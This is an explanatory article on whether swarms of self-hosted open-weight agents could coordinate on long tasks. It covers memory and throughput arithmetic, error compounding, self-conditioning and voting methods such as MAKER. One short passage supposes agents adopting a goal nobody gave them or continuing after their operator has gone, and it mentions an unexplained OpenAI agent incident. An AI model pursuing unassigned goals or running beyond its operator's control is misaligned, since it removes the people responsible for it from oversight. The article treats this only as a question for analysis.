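# Could a swarm of self-hosted open-weight models coordinate toward a shared goal?

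## What a self-hosted swarm is and what it takes to run one

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces the text likely to come next. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude. Others, including Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Meta, publish the weights of some of their models, which anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run. These are called *open-weight models*. "Open source" is a stricter term, because the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires information about the training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases counted in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes that information.

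An operator *self-hosts* such a model by running it on machines he owns or rents, instead of sending requests to the developer's service. This takes little skill for the smaller models. For example, the page that Alibaba's Qwen team publishes for a 4-bit version of Qwen3-32B gives one command that starts a local server and a few lines of code that connect agent software to it. The developer of a self-hosted model doesn't see the requests and can't refuse them or take the model back. The operator can also retrain the model, which Meta gave as its reason for giving a new open-weight model extra safety training, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026).

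Since 2023, programmers have increasingly used language models to carry out tasks as well as to answer questions. Many instances of a model can work at once, message each other and divide a job. Such a group might run on hardware that only its operator controls. Whether it could hold a high-level goal, plan toward it and stay coordinated for days or longer depends partly on the models and partly on practical limits such as memory and speed.

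### Three agents fixing a program

Suppose a small firm has a program that turns invoices into a spreadsheet, and 6 of the program's 40 automated tests fail. The owner wants all 40 to pass and assigns three agents to fix the program.

An *agent* is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, the *harness*, sends it the goal and a list of tools. If the model replies with a request to open a file, for example, the harness opens the file, adds the contents to the conversation and calls the model again. The model retains nothing between calls, so each turn is a separate request whose prompt repeats everything that came before, as *SwiftCache* (2026) explains for multi-turn conversations. An agent's memory is therefore a growing text that the harness stores and resends, and whoever writes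 the harness decides what goes into it. Mozilla claims that changing the harness can affect performance more than changing the model.

In the invoice job, one agent is the *orchestrator*. It reads the test report, works out that four failures come from dates and two from rounding, and assigns each problem to a different *worker*. The three agents form a small *swarm* because they work at the same time and can affect each other's work. For example, the date worker may change a function that the rounding worker's code relies on, causing a test that had passed to fail. Their *shared goal* is to get all 40 tests passing, which neither subtask achieves alone. The tests also serve as the *verifier*, the check on whether a piece of work is correct, though another agent could do this by reviewing the code. If the owner had appointed no orchestrator and let the three agents pick tasks from a common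 list, they would be a *leaderless team*.

Meanwhile the rounding worker's history gets longer. A model can take only so much text into account at once. This limit is its *context window*, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from August 2026, has a window of 262,144 tokens, according to Qwen. An agent that keeps reading source files and test logs will eventually fill its window, and then the harness has to *compact* the history by replacing it with a summary that the model writes. Compaction lets the agent keep working more or less indefinitely, but it loses any details the summary leaves out, which could include the owner's preference for rounding half-cents down.

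### Three versions of the question

In the invoice job, a person set the goal and can measure progress by the number of tests that pass, which rises from 34 to 37 to 40. Agents that lose track of the work can run the tests to see how much is done.

A person can also set a broad goal with no clear measure, such as making the program the one that small firms prefer. The agents then have to decide among themselves what counts as progress, and if they choose wrongly, the mistake may go uncorrected for a long time.

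Or the agents might adopt a goal that nobody gave them, or keep pursuing one after the operator has gone. People who worry about swarms usually have this version in mind. It requires the most of the agents, because they would have to supply whatever the operator used to supply, including a server that somebody pays for and keeps running.

Most experiments and projects concern measurable goals, since researchers need something to score. Studies of agents in simulated worlds touch on broad goals. The nearest case to a goal without an operator is an incident among OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but it involved closed models, and people had set the original task. A swarm that repairs programs well has shown that it can follow a test suite for a long time. Claiming that it could also pursue a broad goal, or one without an operator, requires a separate argument.

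### One set of weights, many contexts

It is natural to picture fifty agents as fifty copies of a model. On a single server there is usually one copy. The weights do not change while the model runs, so the serving software loads them once and applies them to every agent's text. The orchestrator and both workers in the invoice job could be the same file of numbers with three different histories. (They would then also share weaknesses: a misunderstanding that comes from the weights is likely to turn up in all three.)

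The memory needed for a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 500 GB, and one with 27 billion needs about 13.5 GB. Ten copies of the trillion-parameter model would need about 5,000 GB, but ten agents sharing one copy would need about 500 GB plus memory for their contexts.

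The rule is fairly accurate for real files. Qwen3-32B has 32.8 billion parameters at 16 bits, and Qwen's repository for it takes up 65.5 GB, almost exactly two bytes per parameter. Files at 4 bits tend to be larger than the estimate because some parts of the model stay at higher precision. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which gives 1.4 TB by the rule, but the download is about 1.56 TB.

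Most of the largest open-weight models are *mixtures of experts*, which contain many alternative blocks but pass each token through only a few of them. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5, which the company trained to act as an orchestrator, has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active per token, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2.5, claims most powerful open-weight model*. Using only a few blocks per token makes the model faster to run but doesn't reduce the memory it needs by much, because the next token may need different blocks and all of them have to be readily available.

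### What one more agent costs in memory

When a model reads a token, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value, and every later token consults them. Recomputing these for the whole history at every step would be very wasteful, so the server keeps them in the *key-value cache*. With standard attention the size of the cache in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

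For each token, the server stores a key and a value, both lists of numbers, in every key-value head of every layer. Heads are units that work side by side within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each list. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and a head dimension of 128, and each number takes 2 bytes at 16 bits. Each token therefore needs 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or 256 KiB, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. An agent with a history of 32,768 tokens needs 8 GiB of cache (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). Ten such agents need 80 GiB, which is more than the model's weights take at 16 bits.

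Newer designs have cut this figure. Qwen lists 64 layers for Qwen3.8-27B too, but only 16 of them use standard attention, with 4 key-value heads and a head dimension of 256. The formula then gives 64 KiB per token, so the same 32,768-token history takes 2 GiB, a quarter of the earlier figure, and a full window takes 16 GiB. The other 48 layers keep a state of fixed size regardless of text length, which takes less than 0.2 GB per agent by the head counts in the model card. Kimi K3 has a similar mixture of layers. This change in architecture required no new hardware, and it matters a lot for agents that work through hundreds of thousands of tokens.

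Agents can also share part of the cache. If several prompts begin with exactly the same text, such as the same instructions and tool descriptions, the keys and values for that opening are identical and need to be stored only once. *GraniKV* (2026) cites production systems in which the shared opening reaches 23,000 tokens. For ten agents on Qwen3.8-27B with 32,768 tokens each, separate caches would take 20 GiB. If the first 20,000 tokens are the same and stored once, the total falls to about 9 GiB, or slightly more in practice because the fixed-size layers also need stored snapshots.

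An operator can make specialists by giving each agent its own *adapter*, a small set of extra weights trained for its role. The agents can still share one copy of the main weights, but the adapters change the keys and values, so agents with different adapters cannot reuse each other's cache under ordinary serving. In the tests in *ForkKV* (2026), the duplicated cache filled the GPU's memory as the number of simultaneous workflows rose, and throughput collapsed. Specialists that differ only in their written instructions avoid this duplication if their shared instructions come first.

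A swarm that runs out of cache memory slows down before it stops. While an agent waits for a tool, such as a test run, its cache sits idle, and the server may give that memory to another agent. When the first agent resumes, the server has to fetch its cache from slower storage or recompute it from the text. *EfficientAgent* (2026) describes a further step, in which the server suspends requests mid-generation and later recomputes their cache. *MORTIS* (2026) cites measurements in which constant cache eviction made reading a prompt take up to 6.8 times as long and cut generation by up to 66%.

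Better management recovers a good part of this. An agent's next request will almost certainly begin with its old history, so the data it will need is predictable, even though the timing is not. *TripleKV* (Jaiswal, 2026) used this to move data from disk back into main memory early, which cut the share of requests that had to wait for the disk from between 45% and 76% to under 10%. An operator can therefore keep more agents going than fit into GPU memory at once, though this causes delays.

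### How agents divide the speed

To generate a token, the server has to move the model's weights (only the active ones in a mixture of experts) from the GPU's memory to its processors. With few agents, this transfer limits the speed and leaves the processors partly idle. The server can generate one token for each of several agents in the same pass, so they share one transfer of the weights, and each agent adds only its own cache to the data being moved.

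A rough calculation shows the effect for the 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, running on a graphics card that moves 1,000 GB per second, with a history of 32,768 tokens per agent. With one agent, each pass moves 13.5 GB of weights and 2.1 GB of cache, which limits the card to 64 passes, and therefore 64 tokens, per second. With three agents, each pass moves 19.9 GB, and the limit falls to 50 passes per second. Each agent runs about a fifth slower, but together the three can write up to 150 tokens per second, or about 13 million a day. Real software will fall short of these limits.

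Sharing a server brings less benefit as the swarm grows. If a server produces T tokens per second for n agents generating at the same time, each gets T/n on average. T rises steeply with the first few agents, then levels off once the processors are busy or the cache is full. After that, each new agent slows the others down. A hypothetical server that levels off at 2,000 tokens per second gives 20 agents 100 tokens per second each, and 200 agents 10 each. A worker with 200,000 tokens to write finishes in 33 minutes in the smaller swarm and five and a half hours in the larger one. If the other agents need its result before they can continue, the larger swarm may well be slower. Mixtures of experts also benefit less from sharing at small scale, because tokens from different agents use different blocks and the server has to move more blocks.

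*Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a post from the team behind the widely used open-source serving program vLLM, reports that Kimi K3 running on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs generates 118 tokens per second for a single request. The speed rises to 370 with *speculative decoding*, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks the guesses in one pass. A swarm should not count on that threefold gain for every agent, because checking guesses uses processor time that is spare only while few requests are running. The post also describes a choice between fast individual requests and high total output, which any operator of a large model faces. Splitting each layer across the GPUs makes individual requests fast but leaves less effective room for cache, which lowers total output. Spreading the experts over many GPUs raises total output until the network between them limits each user's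 speed. Splitting layers therefore suits an orchestrator that the other agents are waiting for, while spreading experts suits a large group of independent workers.

### Which models fit which hardware

The table sets models from 2026 against hardware that can hold them. What remains has to cover the cache and the server's working memory.

| Hardware | Memory | Model | Needed for the model | Remainder |
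|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer graphics card | 24 GB | Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | about 10 GB |
| Two Mac Studios with M5 Ultra chips | 1,024 GB | Muse Spark Open at 8 bits | 816 GB | about 210 GB |
| One Nvidia B300 GPU | 288 GB | Inkling-Small at 4 bits | 180 GB | about 110 GB |
| Server with eight B300 GPUs | 2,304 GB | Kimi K3 | 1,560 GB | about 740 GB |

Not all of the remaining memory on the consumer card is usable, because vLLM uses only 90% of a device's memory by default, according to its *Qwen3 32B* guide. That leaves about 8 GB for cache, enough for three agents with 32,768 tokens each, or two if the 4-bit file is larger than the rule predicts. A single agent with a full window would not fit without a more compressed cache. The invoice job could therefore run on such a card, but with frequent compaction.

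Muse Spark Open, which Meta released on 15 October 2026, has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Meta says two Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each can hold it, according to Mint. The weights would take 1,632 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so they would have to be stored at about 8 bits or fewer to fit. Meta tested the model locally by having it edit an open-source app and cut video clips. These trials make it plausible that one person can run a model of this size at a desk, but they don't show how many agents the two machines could serve at a useful speed.

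The extra hardware lets an operator run a more capable model. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the best open model that fits on one GPU scored 40 in Mozilla's September report on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, which was 23 points below the top score. The best that fits on one server scored 52.6, which was 10 points below. An operator with a fixed budget can therefore choose between running a few agents on a strong model and many on a weaker one.

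Sources disagree about how much hardware Kimi K3 needs. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's serving configuration lists 64 or more accelerators, while vLLM's *Kimi K3* guide gives a minimum of eight GB300 GPUs, with several machines for production traffic. The lower figure is probably enough to load the model and serve a few requests, and the higher one suits a company with many users. A swarm of a few dozen agents falls between the two. The vLLM guide includes tested set-ups for 1 to 56 simultaneous requests on 16 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, and one for 48 requests on two machines with eight AMD GPUs each. The AMD set-up also reserves 2,399 GB of ordinary memory for cache moved off the GPUs. None of these numbers is a maximum, and because agents pause while their tools run, a set-up that handles 48 simultaneous requests can support more than 48 agents.

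Such machines are also available for rent. Hyperstack, a cloud company with a commercial interest in the result, reports running Kimi K3 with its full million-token window on 32 older H100 GPUs for $64 an hour, or about $1,540 a day. That was a spot price, which usually means that the provider can reclaim the machines at short notice. A swarm meant to run for days can recover from this if the harness stores the agents' text histories and working files outside the rented machines. The swarm can then resume on other GPUs once the new server has loaded the weights and reprocessed every history.

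## Why long chains of dependent steps fail: an experiment on open-weight models

A swarm that runs for days takes thousands of steps, and many of them depend on earlier ones. In the invoice job, a worker that misreads the test report will edit the wrong function, and its later work will build on that mistake. A model that rarely errs on a single step can therefore fail at most long jobs. How soon it fails depends on the chance of an error at each step and on how an error affects later steps.

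Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this with a very simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They distinguish *planning* (deciding what steps to take and in what order) from *execution* (carrying them out). They gave the models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so only execution could go wrong.

### Keeping a running sum

The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. If "doubt" is −64, "alone" is 46 and "adult" is 84, the correct replies are −64, −18 and 66. The model is given both the plan (the sequence of words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary).

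The main experiment used open-weight models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Each model did 100 runs and had to give the total without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking, although seven models are too few to establish a law. This benefit is a little surprising, because the task requires no knowledge that a small model lacks.

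In further tests that did not require keeping a total, the models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers. When they received each number directly and had to add it to their own previous total, accuracy slowly declined. Having to look up each number as well was harder still. The main difficulty therefore seems to be keeping track of a changing state while doing something else. An agent has the same problem when it has to remember which files it has changed and which tests passed afterwards. Its harness can do part of that work by keeping the state in a file. For the running sum in the experiment, a short script would compute the total without error.

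Models could add up far more words when they reasoned before answering. In a separate test, the researchers put many words in one message and looked for the largest number each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 all failed beyond six words, although the last two have about 670 billion and 1 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, managed over 100. Among closed models, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. These models are from 2025, so the gap between open and closed models may have changed. Reasoning helps because a model that writes out intermediate totals does not have to compute the whole sum at once.

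### The arithmetic of dependent steps

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent of each other, and a single error ruins the task. It completes one step with probability p, two steps with probability p × p, and n steps with probability pⁿ. To find the length at which the chance of success has fallen to s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

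n = ln(s) / ln(p)

If each step is 99% accurate, the chain length n that gives a 50% chance of success is −0.6931 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, n is −0.6931 / −0.0010005, or about 693 steps.

| Step accuracy | Steps at a 50% chance of success | Steps at a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single questions, but it makes the chain ten times as long. This is the illusion in the paper's title, and it is one way models' measured time horizons could keep doubling while their scores on short tests level off.

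Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration and do not claim that it holds for real models, and their own results depart from it. A constant step accuracy of 95.5% would give Qwen3-32B a 50% chance of completing 15 turns, but the model was close to perfect on its first step. Measurements of individual turns show that its accuracy fell as the run went on.

Dependence between errors can also make long tasks easier than the formula predicts. If half of a model's runs are perfect and the other half have 98% step accuracy, the average step accuracy is 99%. The chance of completing 69 steps is then about 62%, instead of the 50% the formula predicts, because the errors are concentrated in the bad runs.

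Agents can often recover from errors, so assuming that one error ruins the whole task is often too pessimistic. For example, a worker can undo an edit that breaks a test. If a verifier catches nine out of ten errors and the agent then redoes the step, a model with 99% step accuracy can go about 690 steps before its chance of success drops to half. That is nearly the same gain as cutting the model's error rate tenfold. This only works if a test can detect the errors and the agent responds to them sensibly.

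### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy could fall during a run because the text gets longer or because it contains the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

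Even with an error-free history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone causes some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Larger size reduced the effect of length but not the effect of errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all open-weight and running without reasoning, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but got worse as the share of errors increased. A likely reason is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of wrong sums probably continues with another wrong sum.

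Self-conditioning matters in tasks that can continue after a mistake, which include most of what agents do. An agent that has just made a mistake is more likely to make another, which makes repair harder. Self-conditioning cannot explain why a model fails when one mistake ends the task, because the history contains no errors before that mistake.

Other tests have found similar effects in tasks other than running sums. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), accuracy dropped by 10–42% when the context contained one earlier mistake, and by 24–62% when it contained five. More than three quarters of the wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the context. The models' confidence also rose when the context contained earlier answers, even incorrect ones.

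Sinha and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Reasoning** worked best. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern, or it may have helped that the harness deleted their earlier reasoning. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect.
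- **A shorter history** also helped. Gemma3-12B lasted longer when it saw only its most recent turns. This suits a running sum, where the last total contains everything the model needs, but a programmer's agent may need a decision from three hours ago.
- **Rechecking** gave mixed results. Gemma3 models improved at first, then filled their context windows with checks and collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models with reasoning hardly benefited, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself.
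- **Majority voting** over several answers gave Gemma3-12B only a small gain, though a million-step experiment with small models has since made much more of voting.

Reasoning may not work as well on harder tasks. *Contextual Drag* (2026) raises the possibility that a model can correctly reject a faulty draft and still drift toward similar errors. In the running sum, the models' reasoning never referred back to earlier answers, but an agent repairing a program has to look at its earlier attempts.

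The history experiments suggest a simple precaution for a swarm. When a worker has failed several times, the harness can give the task to a new agent with a clean history and only the current files. The new agent isn't influenced by errors in the old history, but it still has the weaknesses shared by all agents running on the same weights. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found that when a wrong answer wins a vote among repeated samples from one model, the wrong answers cluster more than chance would predict, and this effect is stronger in reasoning-oriented models.

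### Execution and planning in longer agent runs

A running sum has only one correct plan. In real tasks, an agent can also choose a bad plan, so researchers have to work out from a record of the run whether a failure came from the plan or from a mistake in carrying it out. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that self-conditioning resembled what went wrong in about 20% of failures from GAIA (research questions), 33% from WebShop (shopping) and 48% from ALFWorld (household tasks). They acknowledge that the correctness of a step is subjective in such tasks, so these percentages are rough.

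In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) controlled task length more directly. They took short tasks that agents could solve and lengthened them by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They tested two closed models, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. Of 3,132 runs, 1,995 failed.

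In the robot tests, the model had to move three cubes using four basic commands, and it wrote the full plan before the arms moved. GPT-5-mini succeeded in 92.6% of the shortest tasks, then in 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as the tasks grew longer. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate fell from 96.3% to 3.7%. Independent failures cannot plausibly explain these drops, because at 92.6% success per task, it would take a chain of about 34 of the shortest tasks to reach 7.4%. Longer tasks evidently required something the short ones did not, such as putting a cube down before picking up the next.

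A language model then sorted the failures into seven categories. Its labels agreed well with a human's on 40 runs, which is a small sample. It classified 94.9% of robot failures as planning errors, 79.3% of database failures, 74.9% of web failures and 36.7% of operating-system failures. Memory limits accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2.2% of Claude's. (Some captions in the paper give older model names for these figures.)

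These shares may overstate how much planning matters relative to execution, because the planning category is broader than its name. Wang and colleagues count wrong individual actions as planning errors even when the overall plan was sound, whereas Sinha and colleagues would call many of those execution failures. The category for accumulated errors is almost empty, at 0.1% of operating-system failures and none elsewhere, perhaps because the judge gave repeated bad actions some other label. Wang and colleagues also conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. This is plausible, but the published numbers do not establish it because they are broken down by type of task and by model, not by length.

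The other 2026 study, *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026), does include open-weight models. Lee analysed about 7,000 runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each tried 108 office and programming tasks three times. The tasks took about 20 rounds of tool calls on average. Lee lists five of the models as open-source: two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.6, Qwen-3-Coder and Kimi K2.

In 515 of 2,286 combinations of model and task, the same model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Comparing the successful and failed runs within each combination holds the model's ability and the task's difficulty fixed. For each task, Lee identified the tools used in a majority of successful runs by other model families, and measured how closely each run's choice of tools matched that set. Successful runs matched it more closely, but the difference was too small to detect in the first half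 of the run and became clear only near the end. After a call to a tool outside the set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too.

One of GLM-4.6's tasks was to create a milestone on the code-hosting site GitHub. A successful run took six steps. A failed run made the same first five choices, then fetched a web page instead of writing the required file. It made 32 more calls outside the usual set and never wrote the file.

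This looks like self-conditioning, but Lee only observed the runs and did not change their histories. An agent that is already in trouble may try unusual tools, so the unusual calls may be a symptom of the failure. The DeepSeek models also showed almost no difference between successful and failed runs. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs that match the usual tools least, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but nobody has tested this. The difference between successful and failed runs was also larger on shorter tasks. Lee attributes this to longer tasks leaving more time to recover, whereas the pⁿ model assumes that runs cannot recover.

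The same data show that an open model's best performance can be much better than its usual one. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning solved 54.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, close to the 57.4% for Claude 4.5 Opus, the strongest closed model in the set. DeepSeek solved only 16.7% in all three attempts, against 30.6% for Claude. An operator who can check results automatically could make up much of this difference by running the open model several times, but without a check he would not know which attempt to keep.

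### What better step accuracy buys

Cutting a model's error rate per step to a tenth lets it complete a chain of dependent steps about ten times as long with the same chance of success. To complete 1,000 steps without an uncorrected error 99% of the time, a model still needs a step accuracy of about 99.999%, or one error in 100,000 steps.

Dividing the job among agents still leaves every step needing to be right. If 20 workers take 50 steps each and the result depends on all 1,000 steps, the chance of getting them all right at 99.9% accuracy per step is about 37%. But each worker has a shorter history, which should make its steps somewhat more accurate, and a verifier can check each part before the others build on it. A swarm also saves time when the workers run in parallel.

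Carrying out steps more accurately also does little for a model that has chosen the wrong steps. In 65% of Lee's model-task pairs, all three attempts failed. If a model got each step right 99% of the time, random slips would spoil only about 18% of 20-step runs. Unless the models were far less accurate than that, most of these failures must have had another cause, such as a missing skill or a bad plan. Without a test that measures the goal, a more accurate swarm might follow a bad plan for longer.

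## A million steps without an error: small models that vote

An operator who can't get a more accurate model can run the one they have several times on each step and compare the answers. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used this method to complete a puzzle of 1,048,575 dependent moves without a mistake. Their system, MAKER (maximal agentic decomposition, k-threshold error mitigation and red-flagging), ran on a small, cheap model that could not have come close to this result on its own.

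### One move per call

The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post by Cognizant, whose lab built MAKER, reports that reasoning models in earlier tests at Apple failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

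MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the goal, the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, and the harness puts both into the next prompt. No call sees the reasoning of an earlier one, so the history never grows and self-conditioning cannot occur.

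The harness discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and samples another. Meyerson and colleagues found that about 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. In one long answer, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg, found three legal moves where the strategy should leave only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the token limit.

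Each remaining answer counts as one vote. The harness keeps sampling until one answer has k more votes than any other, then accepts it and goes on to the next move.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose that each call independently gives the right answer with probability p, and that all calls that err give the same wrong answer. This makes the vote more likely to fail than in most real cases, where wrong answers are split among several candidates.

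Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. It contains some number w of wrong votes and w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1−p)^w. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is (1−p)^(w+k) × p^w. Dividing the first by the second gives (p/(1−p))^k, whatever w is. Every sequence that the right answer wins has one such mirror image, so the right answer is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one. One of the two eventually wins, and the probability that it is the right one is therefore

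1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.99, (1 − p)/p is 1/99. With k = 3, the vote picks the wrong answer on average once in 99³ + 1 = 970,300 steps. The probability of getting all 1,048,575 votes in the run right is (1 − 1/970,300)^1,048,575, or about 34%. Increasing the required lead to k = 4 raises this to about 99%.

| Required lead (k) | How often a vote picks the wrong answer | Chance that the whole run succeeds |
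|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

Each extra vote of lead makes a wrong result about 99 times rarer, so it allows a chain about 99 times as long at the same overall risk. This is why k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For s steps and a target probability of success t, the required lead is approximately

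k ≈ ln(s / ln(1/t)) / ln(p / (1 − p))

rounded up. At 99% accuracy and a target of 90%, a thousand steps need a lead of 2, a million need 4 and a billion need 5. A step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, so the total cost grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. Without voting, the chance of success falls exponentially with length, as in the pⁿ model.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that a single long answer can go wrong at every move, just as a million separate calls can, but that separate calls allow correction at each move. Voting on longer calls would also take much more compute, because the harness would have to wait for whole sequences to match, and a model with 99% accuracy on each move gets 100 moves in a row right only 37% of the time.

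### What it cost, and how open-weight models compared

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured each model's error rate on a random sample of moves. They then used the formulas to project the lead and the cost needed for a 95% chance of finishing without an error. The table gives some of these projections.

| Model | Weights | Error rate per move | Required lead (k) | Projected cost |
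|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | closed | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | closed | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-oss-20b | open | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
| Kimi K2 | open | 3.93% | 6 | $22,900 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | open | 5.69% | 6 | $14,600 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | closed | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |
| Qwen3-235B | open | 23.42% | 15 | $11,500 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | open | 100% | none | none |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made about 16 times as many errors as gpt-4.1-mini, but doubling the lead an answer needs to win the vote makes up for that, and its tokens cost an eighth as much. It was slightly more accurate than Kimi K2, which has 50 times as many parameters. Size evidently matters little when each step is this simple, although a model can still be too small. Llama-3.2-3B got every move wrong, so voting can't correct its errors.

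The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini for the full run because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the one hosting the open-weight models, so the million-step result is for a closed model. An answer needed a lead of three votes to win, and the first three votes settled the vast majority of moves. The run finished without an error, which had a chance of about 99% according to the formula.

### When the copies share a mistake

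The formula requires p to be above one half at every step, and a high average does not guarantee that. If p is 0.4 at a single step in the million, the right answer wins that step only 16% of the time with a lead of 4. Raising the lead to 10 cuts this to under 2%, because more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. A self-hosted swarm is exposed to this problem because its agents share one set of weights.

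To check for shared mistakes, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves and found none that it got wrong both times. This rules out only strong correlation, because at an error rate of 0.22% each run would contain only about 22 errors. The full run did show some correlation. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two moves, but this happened far more often when the researchers allowed long answers and repaired bad formatting. Discarding long or badly formatted answers removed some of the extra double errors.

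Move 10,241 took 18 votes, more than any other. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in some answers the model read one list backwards and moved disk 13 onto a peg with disk 2 on top, which is illegal. Some of these answers put disk 13 at the beginning of the new list and others put it at the end, so the harness counted them as two candidates. If it had counted them as one, the right answer might have had more trouble winning. A few lines of code that checked whether a move was legal would have rejected both candidates.

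Because of this weakness, the method that had managed a million moves in one puzzle usually failed within 168 in another. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested one-move calls with voting on Checkers Jumping, in which the player swaps two rows of pieces. They too gave the model the strategy. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the version with 11 pieces in each row, which takes 143 moves, in 76% of runs, but the 168-move version, with 12 in each row, in only 16%. The model made almost no errors on most steps, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, and extra votes did not help.

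Their remedy is lookahead. If the first votes disagree, the harness prompts the model for the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before it, and counts what each sequence implies for the current move. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to detect it. With lookahead, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 56% of runs at n = 12 and 76% at n = 13. But lookahead only starts when the votes disagree, so a mistake that every copy makes is still accepted.

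Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured shared mistakes in open-weight models as the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. For Qwen3-32B, turning reasoning on raised this probability from 30% to 49% on competition mathematics problems and from 61% to 74% on four-option science questions. Reasoning is still worth using, because it reduced by a factor of 2.7 the share of problems on which most samples were wrong. None of the seven methods for giving confident answers more weight reliably beat a plain majority vote on any of the eight models and five benchmarks. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of the difficult science questions tested.

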